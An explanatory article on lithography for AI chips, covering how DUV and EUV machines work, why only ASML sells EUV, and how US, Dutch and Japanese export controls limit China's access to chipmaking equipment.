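# Chinese chip self-sufficiency, ASML's lithography machines and the US-China AI competition

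## Why do AI chips depend on lithography?

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. A finer pattern fits more transistors (the electronic switches that do the calculating) onto each chip. The chips behind the leading AI models have patterns so fine that their makers print the most demanding layers with extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and China has never received one. The US government pushed the Dutch government to block a sale in 2019, and export controls have kept the machines out ever since, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Chinese factories instead use the previous generation of machines, which print with deep-ultraviolet light (DUV).

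Six companies matter most in what follows:

- ASML builds lithography machines of both generations.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It began production at the "7 nm" generation in 2018 and now makes "2 nm" chips.
- Nvidia, in the United States, designs AI chips and has foundries make them.
- SMIC is China's leading foundry, and its best mass-production process is roughly a "7 nm" one.
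- Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend.
- CXMT is China's largest maker of memory chips.

### The wafer cycle

A wafer is a polished slice of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 divides the making of a single chip layer into seven steps. A machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. Another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer. The wafer then enters the lithography machine, which sends light through a patterned plate called a mask, or reflects light off it, and focuses a shrunken image of the pattern on the photoresist. The machine exposes one small field at a time, moving the wafer between exposures until it has covered the whole surface.

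The factory then bakes and develops the wafer. In the usual kind of resist, light makes the exposed areas soluble, so the developer washes them away and leaves openings in the shape of the pattern. Etching gases eat into the film through those openings. The factory may then bombard the wafer with ions, which change how well parts of the silicon conduct. Finally, it strips off the remaining resist and adds the next film.

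A modern chip goes through this cycle dozens of times. TSMC's 5 nm process needs 81 masks and uses EUV on more than ten layers, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first version of TSMC's 3 nm process has about 25 EUV layers. ASML says it takes hundreds of steps and up to six months to turn a bare wafer into finished chips. In *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an article for ASML, Li (2023) gives a time of more than three months and a total of thousands of steps, presumably because she counts smaller operations.

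Even the most advanced factories print most of their layers with DUV. A country with plenty of good DUV machines but no EUV could still make most of an advanced chip in the usual way. It would have difficulty mainly with the finest layers, which contain the transistors and the wiring closest to them.

### How fine can light print?

ASML gives the standard formula for the smallest feature a lithography machine can print. For a pattern of evenly spaced lines it reads:

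smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can collect, and in air it cannot exceed 1. Immersion DUV machines keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to as much as 1.35 in ASML's DUV machines, including the *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the angle of the light, the resist, and deliberate distortions of the mask that cancel out blurring.

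For immersion DUV, with light of 193 nm:

0.27 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 38.6 nm

For EUV, with light of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33:

0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 13.1 nm

These figures match the ratings of real machines. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists a resolution of 38 nm for the company's immersion machine, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists 13 nm for the EUV machines. The EUV wavelength is 14 times shorter, but the resolution is only about three times finer because the EUV machines' mirrors collect a much narrower cone of light than the immersion machine's optics do. The EUV machines have to use mirrors because glass absorbs EUV light, which is made by hitting tin droplets with a laser.

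Better resists and masks can lower k1, but diffraction prevents it from going below 0.25 in a single exposure. A mask of evenly spaced lines splits light into several beams, and the closer the lines, the wider the angle between neighbouring beams. A single beam lights the wafer evenly and prints no pattern. The lens must therefore collect at least two beams, which interfere to form stripes on the wafer.

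SemiWiki expresses the spacing between neighbouring beams as the wavelength divided by the pitch, which makes the limit easy to derive. If light arrives straight on, the central beam passes through the middle of the lens, and its neighbour gets in only if wavelength / pitch is no larger than the numerical aperture. That corresponds to k1 = 0.5. Engineers can do better by tilting the light, so that one beam enters at one edge of the lens and its neighbour at the opposite edge. The spacing can then be twice the numerical aperture:

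wavelength / pitch ≤ 2 × numerical aperture

The pitch must therefore be at least wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture), and the half-pitch at least 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture. If the pitch is any smaller, the second beam misses the lens.

The calculated resolution limit for immersion DUV is 35.7 nm, and ASML had almost reached it by 2007. *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography* (2007) describes a machine that demonstrated 36.5 nm, a k1 of about 0.255. Its successors have mostly improved in speed and accuracy. The 2007 machine handled 131 wafers an hour, and the NXT:1980Fi handles 330.

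A lithography machine can print lines only so close together in one exposure. Chipmakers can get around this limit by printing a layer in several exposures or etching steps and interleaving the resulting lines. This technique is called multipatterning, and China's advanced chips depend on it.

### Process nodes and density

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or process node, after a length, such as "7 nm" or "3 nm", but no feature on the chip has to be that length. In TSMC's 7 nm process, transistor gates repeat every 57 nm and the standard block of circuitry is 240 nm tall, according to Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*. A 57 nm pitch is a half-pitch of 28.5 nm, which is too fine for one immersion exposure but well within EUV's range.

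Transistor density is a better guide than the name. The research institute Epoch AI gives TSMC's N3P process, which will make Nvidia's Rubin chips, about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, has 113 million. (Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7 nm process in one place and a 5–7 nm-class process in another, which is about as much precision as these labels can bear.)

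Doubling transistor density lets a designer fit roughly twice as many arithmetic units into the same area. A designer can also make the chip bigger, but only up to the maximum size of the lithography machine's exposure field. ASML lists that maximum as 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², for its NXE:3600D EUV model. Large AI processors are already close to that size.

Denser chips also do more computation per watt. Smaller transistors hold less charge and the wires between them are shorter, so each switching operation takes less energy. TSMC reports that its 2 nm process offers either 15% more speed or 30% less power than its 3 nm process, along with at least 15% more density. Doing the same work on 30% less power means about 1.4 times as much computation per watt. Finer printing accounts for only part of this gain, since the 2 nm process also introduces a new transistor shape.

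### Making them in quantity

A chip factory has to print fine patterns on every layer of every wafer, at a price customers will pay, which is harder than printing one once in a laboratory.

A finished wafer holds many copies of the same circuit, and a saw cuts it into separate pieces called dies. Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects land more or less at random, so the chance that a die escapes all of them falls exponentially as its area grows:

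yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

A mediocre manufacturing process hurts AI chips far more than phone chips because AI chips are larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor. If 70% of those dies work, the process has about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and at the same defect rate only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. Ignoring the waste at the wafer's edge, one wafer would give about 360 good phone chips or 11 good large ones. Designers partly offset this by building spare units into big dies and switching off the faulty ones, so usable yields can be higher than these figures.

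Overlay is how accurately one printed layer lines up with the layer beneath it. Even a sharply printed wire is useless if it misses its contact. ASML quotes an overlay of 2.5 nm for the NXT:1980Fi when different machines of that model print successive layers. Its newer EUV machine, the NXE:3800E, achieves 0.9 nm, compared with 1.1 nm for its predecessor, according to van Gerven in *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*. *ASML EUV Dominance & China’s Semiconductor Equipment Push* (TrendForce, 2025) points out that mixing machines from different manufacturers makes alignment worse. A new Chinese machine added to a line of ASML machines would start with that disadvantage.

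Throughput is the number of wafers a machine exposes per hour. ASML specifies 220 for the NXE:3800E, fewer than for its fast DUV machines. These figures count single passes, and each wafer needs many. In a process with 81 exposures, a machine that handles 330 wafers an hour does enough exposures for about four finished wafers an hour, and each additional exposure lowers that number. The lost output is expensive because equipment accounts for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion price of a new factory, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*.

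### What is inside an AI chip?

"Chip" can mean either a single die or a finished package, and an AI chip is a package containing several dies. The logic dies do the arithmetic. The stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to them are made of memory dies, which hold data and feed it to the logic dies. The logic dies and HBM sit on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring and no transistors. Its thousands of short connections move far more data than a circuit board could. Nvidia's Blackwell package combines two logic dies of nearly the maximum size with eight stacks of HBM.

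Different companies make the parts of an AI chip. TSMC makes Nvidia's logic dies and supplies the packaging that joins them to memory. Huawei increasingly relies on SMIC for logic. Nvidia's HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, while CXMT has only begun to expand its own HBM production.

Logic dies need the finest lithography of any part in an AI chip package, while the interposer's wiring is coarse by comparison. Memory makers have long managed with DUV, though ASML reports that they are adopting EUV for more layers. But a package needs all of its parts, so a country with enough logic dies and too little HBM is still short of AI chips.

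### Counting in H100-equivalents

AI chips vary so much in performance that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's rated peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at about 1,000 trillion, counts as about half an H100. The older Ascend 910C does not support that 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit performance instead. By January 2026, the world's AI chips added up to more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

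The unit measures peak arithmetic performance but not memory, the links between chips, or software. Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT use the same logic die, so they score similarly in this unit, but the 950DT moves 4 terabytes per second to and from memory and the 950PR only 1.6. This gives the 950DT a large advantage in generating text, because a model has to read its stored parameters repeatedly to do so.

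Software can matter even more. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same rack of Nvidia chips produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip with one software framework and 9,228 with another. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative index for running models that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Measuring Chinese chips in H100-equivalents can understate or overstate their performance. Huawei's 950DT counts as half an H100 although its memory bandwidth is about the same, so the unit understates its performance on work that depends on memory. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than their H100-equivalent rating implies.

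## How does an EUV machine work, and why does only ASML sell one?

No lamp or ordinary laser gives strong light at 13.5 nm, so an EUV machine makes it by turning tin into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost some of their electrons. Mirrors carry the light to the wafer but absorb nearly all of it on the way. ASML and its suppliers needed more than twenty years to get enough light through the machine for a factory to use it profitably.

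### From tin droplet to wafer

A generator fires a stream of microscopic droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, where a carbon dioxide laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet to give the laser a wider target, and the second turns the tin into a plasma hot enough to give off a burst of EUV light. ASML says the plasma becomes 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The company's latest commercial light sources repeat this process 60,000 times a second.

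Current sources produce 600 watts of EUV light, according to TechSpot. Each droplet therefore yields about 10 millijoules, roughly the energy needed to lift a one-gram weight by a metre.

The plasma emits light in every direction. A large curved mirror called the collector gathers some of it and focuses it through a small opening into the rest of the machine. The collector sits close to the exploding tin, so hydrogen flows through the chamber to keep debris off it.

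The rest of the light's path is also in a vacuum, because air absorbs EUV light. An ordinary metal mirror would absorb most of it too. ASML and the German optics company Zeiss instead use mirrors with more than 100 very thin layers of alternating materials. Each boundary between layers reflects only a little light, but the reflections reinforce one another if they come back in step. For light arriving almost head-on, each pair of layers must lengthen the round trip by one wavelength:

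2 × thickness of one pair = 13.5 nm

Each pair of layers is therefore about 6.75 nm thick, or a few dozen atoms, and that thickness has to be right across the whole mirror. Zeiss works to an accuracy finer than the diameter of a silicon atom, according to TrendForce. Even a good mirror of this kind reflects only about 70% of the light.

A group of mirrors called the illuminator shapes the beam and directs it at the mask. An EUV mask is itself a multilayer mirror, unlike a DUV mask, which is a glass plate that lets light through. An absorbing material covers parts of the EUV mask in the shape of the circuit pattern. The bare areas reflect light into the projection optics, another group of mirrors that shrinks the image to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the wafer.

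The beam covers only a narrow strip of the mask at a time. To print a whole field, the machine slides the mask and the wafer in opposite directions until the strip has swept across the pattern. Because the image is a quarter of the size of the original, the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer. The stage carrying the wafer positions it to within a nanometre and checks and adjusts the position 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*

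Heat can spoil this precision. In ASML's *Financial performance*, finance chief Roger Dassen writes that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can have huge implications. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree, so a 300 mm wafer that warms by a thousandth of a degree becomes about 0.8 nm wider, nearly as much as the entire 0.9 nm overlay figure for ASML's NXE:3800E.

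### Why source power decides throughput

Between the source and the wafer, the light reflects about eleven times, counting the mask. If each reflection keeps 70% of it, the share that arrives is:

0.7^11 ≈ 0.02

From a 600-watt source, that leaves about 12 watts at the wafer, before other losses. Small differences in mirror quality have a large effect. If each mirror reflected 65% of the light, only 0.65^11, or about 0.9%, would remain, and the machine would need a source more than twice as powerful to do the same work.

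The resist needs a certain dose of light energy per square centimetre, so a weaker beam has to spend longer on each field. A more sensitive resist would need a smaller dose, but lowering the dose makes the edges of the printed lines rougher. Each EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a 193 nm photon, so the same dose already contains only about a fourteenth as many photons. With fewer photons, chance has a larger effect on how many land in each spot, which makes the edges uneven.

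It is possible to estimate how much of the machine's time goes on exposure. TechSpot reports 220 wafers an hour at 600 watts and more than 330 at a planned 1,000 watts. That is 16.4 seconds per wafer today and 10.9 seconds in future. Suppose each wafer takes a fixed time for handling and movement, plus an exposure time that shrinks in proportion to power:

fixed time + E / 600 = 16.4 seconds

fixed time + E / 1,000 = 10.9 seconds

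E is the source energy needed per wafer. The solution is about 14 seconds of exposure at 600 watts and about 3 seconds of fixed time for everything else. The fixed time is probably longer than that, because ASML is likely to speed up the moving parts as well. But exposure probably still takes most of the time, which is why a more powerful source lets the machine print so many more wafers.

ASML's 2010 prototype had a one-watt source, which by the same estimate would need more than two hours to expose a wafer. By 2018, when EUV machines were ready for volume production, the sources had reached 250 watts, according to Sacra's *EUV power drives ASML vulnerabilities*.

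ASML first demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025. TechSpot attributes the improvement to doubling the number of droplets and adding a laser pulse to shape them. heise online's *EUV Lithography* gives a rate of 300,000 laser shots a second, which would match 100,000 droplets a second, each hit three times. Each droplet would still yield about 10 millijoules, so the extra power would come from using more droplets.

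ASML's 1,000 W EUV source is still a proof of concept, according to van Gerven's *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (2026), which reports a projected eventual throughput of 400–500 wafers an hour. An ASML executive cited in TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output* (2026) gives a nearer target of about 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade.

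### What ASML sells, and at what price

ASML sells two families of EUV machine. The NXE machines have a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.33 and do nearly all of the EUV printing in today's factories. The newer EXE machines, called "high-NA", have an aperture of 0.55 and can print finer lines.

| Model | Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | 0.33 | 13 nm | 160 |
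| NXE:3800E | 0.33 | 13 nm | 220 |
| EXE:5000 | 0.55 | 8 nm | about 110 |
| EXE:5200B | 0.55 | 8 nm | 175 |

(The 8 nm figure comes from the resolution formula with the same k1 of 0.32 as for the NXE machines. The throughput of the EXE:5000 follows from ASML's statement that its successor is 60% more productive.)

High-NA machines are only now moving out of development. ASML's customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on them by the end of 2025, and ASML expects the machines to start supporting high-volume manufacturing in 2027. Samsung and TSMC committed to using them in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

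ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024. The 2025 total was made up of 44 NXE machines and four EXE machines. EUV revenue rose much faster than the number of machines, by 39%, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. ASML told investors that most of the NXE machines it sold were the faster 3800E, and that their price had risen in line with their productivity, meaning the number of wafers they can print.

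ASML's accounts imply an average price of around €240 million per EUV machine. EUV made up 48% of the company's system revenue in 2025, according to Li (2026) in *ASML 2025*. Total system sales were €24.5 billion, which works out at about €245 million per EUV machine. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines, or about €241 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). High-NA machines cost more, at $350 million each according to Nikkei Asia.

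An EUV machine running nonstop at 220 wafers an hour would make about 1.9 million wafer exposures a year. TSMC's first 3 nm process has about 25 EUV layers, so one machine could support at most about 6,400 finished wafers a month. A factory making 50,000 wafers a month would need at least eight machines, costing nearly €2 billion, plus extra machines to cover downtime.

ASML expects EUV revenue to grow by more than 45% in 2026 and demand for its lithography machines to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028. It had already planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2028 and is looking for ways to add more. Because other customers are waiting for machines, ASML probably loses few EUV sales at present by being unable to sell to China.

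### Who makes the parts?

ASML designs and assembles its machines but buys most of what goes into them. About 5,100 suppliers across all its products provide around 80% of its bill of materials. TrendForce estimates that ASML makes only about 15% of the parts of an EUV machine, which has more than 100,000 components and weighs 180 tons. Nikkei Asia puts the high-NA model at "millions" of components, presumably because its count includes much smaller pieces.

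| Part | Main maker | Is there a second source? |
|---|---|---|
| Drive laser | Trumpf, Germany | Not in commercial EUV machines |
| Light source | Cymer, United States (owned by ASML) | No |
| Mirrors and other optics | Carl Zeiss SMT, Germany | No |
| Mask handler | ASML, Connecticut | No, ASML makes it itself |
| Wafer stage and handler | VDL, Netherlands | Not publicly known |
| Photoresist | JSR and other Japanese companies | Yes |
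| Blank masks | Hoya and AGC, Japan | Yes, each other |

Zeiss is the hardest supplier to replace. ASML's annual report names Carl Zeiss SMT, a Zeiss subsidiary, as the sole supplier of its lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors. Zeiss's output limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML says it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss stopped supplying optics for a long period. ASML paid €1 billion for 24.9% of Carl Zeiss SMT in 2016.

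The optics for one high-NA machine contain about 65,000 parts and take a year to produce. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that developing them took more than 10 million working hours, or nearly 6,000 years of work for one person at 1,700 hours a year. A competitor cannot order the same optics because, according to AI Futures Project, ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from providing EUV components to anyone else.

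ASML describes its purchasing policy as "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means buying a part from one company while making sure that another could make it. But ASML also says that EUV parts are often so specialised that using several suppliers makes no economic sense. This is easy to believe, because a company that develops a unique module for EUV machines can sell only about 50 a year, plus spares, and a second supplier would have to share that market.

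Chipmakers buy resist and masks themselves, so these materials are outside ASML's supply chain, but an EUV machine can't print anything without them. China also depends on imports for these materials. AI Futures Project puts Chinese companies' share at below 1% even for the resists used with older DUV light, and says they have barely begun researching EUV resists.

Two of the table's entries are American: Cymer, and the mask handler, which comes from Connecticut. This American content gives Washington a legal basis for controlling exports of a machine that a Dutch company assembles in the Netherlands.

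China also has some leverage over the supply chain. ASML's machines contain magnets made with rare earth elements, and in 2025 China restricted exports of several of these elements. ASML had begun preparing in early 2024 and reports no material effect on its customers. China suspended the restrictions until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade agreement with the United States.

### From a consortium to a working factory

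In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers formed EUV LLC, a consortium that funded EUV research at US national laboratories. AI Futures Project treats this as the start of commercial development. Researchers did not yet know how to produce enough EUV light, or which material to make it from. ASML worked with liquid xenon before switching to tin.

ASML shipped its first sample machines in 2006. These could print test patterns, but factories did not use EUV for production until 2019, largely because the light source was too weak. The 2010 prototype, with a one-watt source, let customers start exploring EUV but was far too slow for production.

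ASML introduced the NXE family in 2013 and bought Cymer the same year, bringing light source development in-house. It shipped its first machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. TSMC and Samsung were using EUV in production by 2019, and TSMC began commercial production of its 5 nm process with EUV in 2020.

Intel, TSMC and Samsung, the customers that most wanted EUV, helped fund its development by investing in ASML in 2012. Their alternative was more and more multipatterning with DUV. AI Futures Project argues that ASML could get through the long pre-commercial period only because of this investment. The investment also gave the three companies less reason to support a rival machine.

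Nikon and Canon once matched or surpassed ASML, and both also worked on EUV. AI Futures Project says they failed at the last stage, which was to build a machine that produced wafers reliably enough to be profitable for its maker and its buyers.

The two Japanese companies had also fallen behind in DUV before EUV was ready. TrendForce traces ASML's lead to several steps. In 1998 ASML moved to 193 nm light faster than anyone else. In 2001 it introduced a machine with two wafer stages, which can measure one wafer while exposing another. ASML overtook both Japanese companies in 2002 and widened the gap with immersion lithography, which it developed with TSMC.

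Nikon and Canon therefore probably had less lithography income to spend on EUV just as its cost was rising, while the largest chipmakers were investing in ASML. By 2024 ASML had about 94% of the whole lithography market. Nikon and Canon still compete with it in DUV, but neither sells an EUV machine.

ASML's spending on research and development also makes it hard for a newcomer to catch up. It grew from €2.0 billion in 2019 to €4.7 billion in 2025 and totaled €23 billion over those seven years. That total covers DUV machines and measuring equipment as well as EUV, but a challenger would have to match much of it while earning little or nothing from sales.

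New approaches could eventually weaken ASML's position. In the United States, xLight is developing a particle accelerator that would supply EUV light to ASML's machines, and Substrate is trying to build a lithography system that uses X-rays. Both projects are at an early stage. xLight would replace only the light source, so chipmakers would still need ASML for the rest of the machine.

### What is hard to copy?

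The basic design of an EUV machine is public. Researchers have published on it for decades, so an imitator can learn that tin works and that the mirrors need many layers, and can skip the work on xenon and other dead ends. But it still has to build the parts, make them work together and improve the machine until a factory can rely on it.

The parts are difficult to make because several of them push a separate field of engineering to its limit. A competitor would need its own equivalent of Zeiss for optics, Trumpf for lasers and Cymer for light sources. Zeiss and Trumpf were already world leaders before they worked on EUV. One excellent part cannot easily make up for a weaker one. Even with a light source as good as ASML's, slightly poorer mirrors would waste much of the light.

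Much of the necessary knowledge is also spread across people who understand only their own part of the machine. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source mostly do not know how the optics work. He thinks it would be "extremely difficult" to reproduce an EUV machine in a few years. He has an obvious interest in that being true, but Andreas Erdmann, who leads lithography research at the German institute Fraunhofer IISB, makes a similar point. Erdmann says a builder needs mechanics, electronics, chemistry, mathematics and computation as well as good optics, all working together.

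Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning engineers learn it by doing the work and would struggle to write it down. ASML says people with the expertise it needs are scarce and generally cannot be hired from other industries, so it trains them itself. Thieves have stolen some of its intellectual property, but an engineer cannot learn from stolen drawings why a machine drifts out of alignment after a month of use. Hiring experienced people helps more, and former ASML employees contributed to China's EUV prototype. According to TrendForce, Chinese attempts to copy even the older DUV machines by taking them apart failed because the machines were damaged, and the owners had to ask ASML for help.

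The time ASML's machines have spent in working factories may be the hardest thing to copy. Customers expose millions of production wafers, and ASML uses the data on overlay and throughput to improve the next model. It also improves machines it has already sold. For example, ASML delivered some NXE:3800Es before the model reached its full 220 wafers an hour, and later upgraded them in customers' factories.

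EUV lithography takes skilled customers as well as a skilled toolmaker. When a wafer comes out badly, the cause may be the lithography machine or any of hundreds of other steps, and the factory's engineers have to work out which. A TSMC director responsible for EUV called his company and ASML "one team", according to AI Futures Project.

A newcomer has trouble getting this experience. Its first machines will be slower and less accurate than ASML's, and a factory that uses them will lose wafers and money. Unless a factory accepts that loss, the newcomer will not get the production data it needs to improve the machines. Intel, TSMC and Samsung put up with years of poor EUV machines because nobody could offer a better one. Chinese chipmakers are in the same position with EUV, since they cannot buy ASML's machines. They will have less reason to put up with a poor Chinese DUV machine while they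 can still use one from ASML.

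## What do the export controls on chipmaking equipment forbid and allow?

Chinese chipmakers cannot buy ASML's EUV machines or its best immersion DUV models, but they can buy many of its other machines. The older immersion models need a Dutch licence, which ASML can still get for some Chinese factories. Dry DUV machines, which have no water under the lens, generally need no Dutch licence. These restrictions come from overlapping American, Dutch and Japanese rules, some of which apply to all of China and others only to particular companies or factories.

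### Who needs a licence, and from whom?

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American controls. An exporter of a controlled item has to ask BIS for a licence. BIS may judge each application on its merits or apply a presumption of denial, meaning it will refuse unless it sees a strong reason to approve. The American "bans" reported in newspapers are often licence requirements with a presumption of denial.

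BIS can require a licence because of:

- the item, such as an EUV machine
- the buyer, if BIS has put it on the Entity List, a register of organisations that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy
- the use, so that even an ordinary machine may need a licence if it will help to make advanced chips (for logic chips, "16/14 nm" and below).

A machine that ASML ships from the Netherlands to China never passes through the United States, but the foreign direct product rule can bring it under American control anyway. The rule covers foreign goods made directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment is itself a product of such technology, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024). In December 2024 BIS extended it to some chipmaking machines that merely contain a chip made with American technology. Virtually every complex machine does,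 as the House Select Committee on the CCP points out. (This committee of the US Congress investigates the Chinese Communist Party.)

The US government has hardly used this power against its main allies. BIS exempted 33 countries from the new equipment rule, including the Netherlands and Japan, on the understanding that those two would run similar controls. ASML therefore needs only Dutch permission for most of what it ships from the Netherlands. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in November 2026, would press both countries to adopt the American rules in full.

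Dutch controls start from the European Union's list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses and need a licence to leave the EU. A member state may add its own items for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands has done with chipmaking equipment. The exporter applies to Dutch customs, and the foreign trade minister is responsible for the decision, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Dutch government stresses that it assesses each case and that the measure "is not an export ban" (*The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024).

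The Netherlands seems able to control exports on its own, even of items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The arrangement is an agreement on dual-use exports among more than forty states, including Russia, and adding an item requires consensus. The Dutch order of 2023 dealt specifically with equipment missing from the EU list, and an extension in 2024 took effect the day after publication. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* claims that neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government can control items outside the arrangement on its own, which looks too strong for the Netherlands at least.

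Japan's controls matter because Nikon also makes immersion machines. According to the House Select Committee, Japan has nationwide controls on China similar to the American ones, and it restricts some tools from the equipment maker Tokyo Electron depending on the buyer.

### How the controls built up

The Dutch government blocked the EUV sale in 2019. In December 2020, BIS put SMIC, China's leading foundry, on the Entity List, though on fairly lenient terms.

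On 7 October 2022 BIS issued its first broad set of rules, which controlled AI chips, equipment for making advanced chips, and the help Americans could give to advanced chip production in China. The rules left a large gap in lithography. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* quotes ASML as saying it could still ship all its non-EUV machines from the Netherlands. In early 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to restrict some immersion machines.

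The Netherlands published its part of that deal on 30 June 2023. The order took effect on 1 September and required an export licence for the NXT:2000i and every later immersion model. Sales to China continued at first. Shilov's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China* reports that the Dutch government later revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. Mint's *US-China tech war* reports that ASML told investors in January 2024 that it expected no licences that year to sell the NXT:2000i and above to China. Accounts that date the Dutch restriction to January 2024 probably refer to this practical cut-off.

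BIS had meanwhile gone further with new rules, which it announced on 17 October 2023 and published on 25 October. They covered more equipment and also applied to two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, if the buyer was one of a small number of advanced factories. The US justified this on the grounds that the machines contained American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences from two governments, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, which draws on Reuters.

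The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models on 7 September 2024. The official text, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), predicted nine applications at first and five a year after that. ASML was selling far more machines than that, so one application presumably covers many.

On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), more types of chipmaking equipment and related software. Exporting a software key now requires the same permission as exporting the program it unlocks. The HBM controls made it harder for China to combine its own logic dies with imported memory. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List that day, according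 to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

The Netherlands amended its list again in January 2025, effective 1 April. In November 2025 the EU added the newest class of immersion machines to its common list, so every member state must now license their export. The 1970i and 1980i remain on the Dutch national list.

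### Which machines can China buy today?

The Dutch list describes immersion machines by performance and does not name models. A machine falls under it if its resolution is 45 nm or finer, using the formula given earlier with k1 fixed at 0.25. For light of 193 nm, that means:

numerical aperture ≥ 0.25 × 193 nm / 45 nm ≈ 1.07

No lens can reach this in air, so the threshold catches immersion machines and leaves out dry ones.

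Overlay then separates newer immersion machines from older ones. The rules use the overlay when the same machine prints both layers, which is smaller than the overlay between two different machines. Machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, such as the NXT:2100i at 0.9 nm, are now on the EU list. Those above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm are on the Dutch list, and Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* identifies these as the 1970i and 1980i.

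| ASML machine | Chinese factories that make advanced chips | Other Chinese factories |
|---|---|---|
| EUV, all models | No | No |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:2000i and newer | No | No |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:1970i and 1980i | No | Yes, with a Dutch licence |
| Dry DUV and older types | Usually, if shipped from the Netherlands | Yes |

Each "No" describes how governments use their licensing powers. The Dutch government could allow a sale without changing the law, and it could start refusing licences for the 1980i. As of November 2026, it still preferred to decide case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

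In 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked ASML executives whether one of the company's EUV machines could have reached China. ASML denied it, and the Commerce Department did not say whether it had any evidence, according to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines*. An EUV machine would be hard to smuggle because of its size, and even harder to run without ASML's support.

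### Country, company and factory

Export controls are simplest to enforce when they cover a whole country. No Chinese company may have an EUV machine, so an inspector who found one in China would know that the control had failed. If a model is legal in one factory but not another, the inspector also has to know who owns the machine and what they are making with it.

The American restriction on the NXT:1980i applied to advanced plants such as SMIC South, which has 7 nm production lines. SMIC could order the machine for a different plant that makes 28 nm chips, but the same machine can also print 7 nm chips with multipatterning. SMIC could later move it to the advanced plant or start making advanced chips at the 28 nm plant. Either step could break the export rules, but BIS would struggle to find out, because its inspectors need permission from the Chinese authorities, as IAPS notes.

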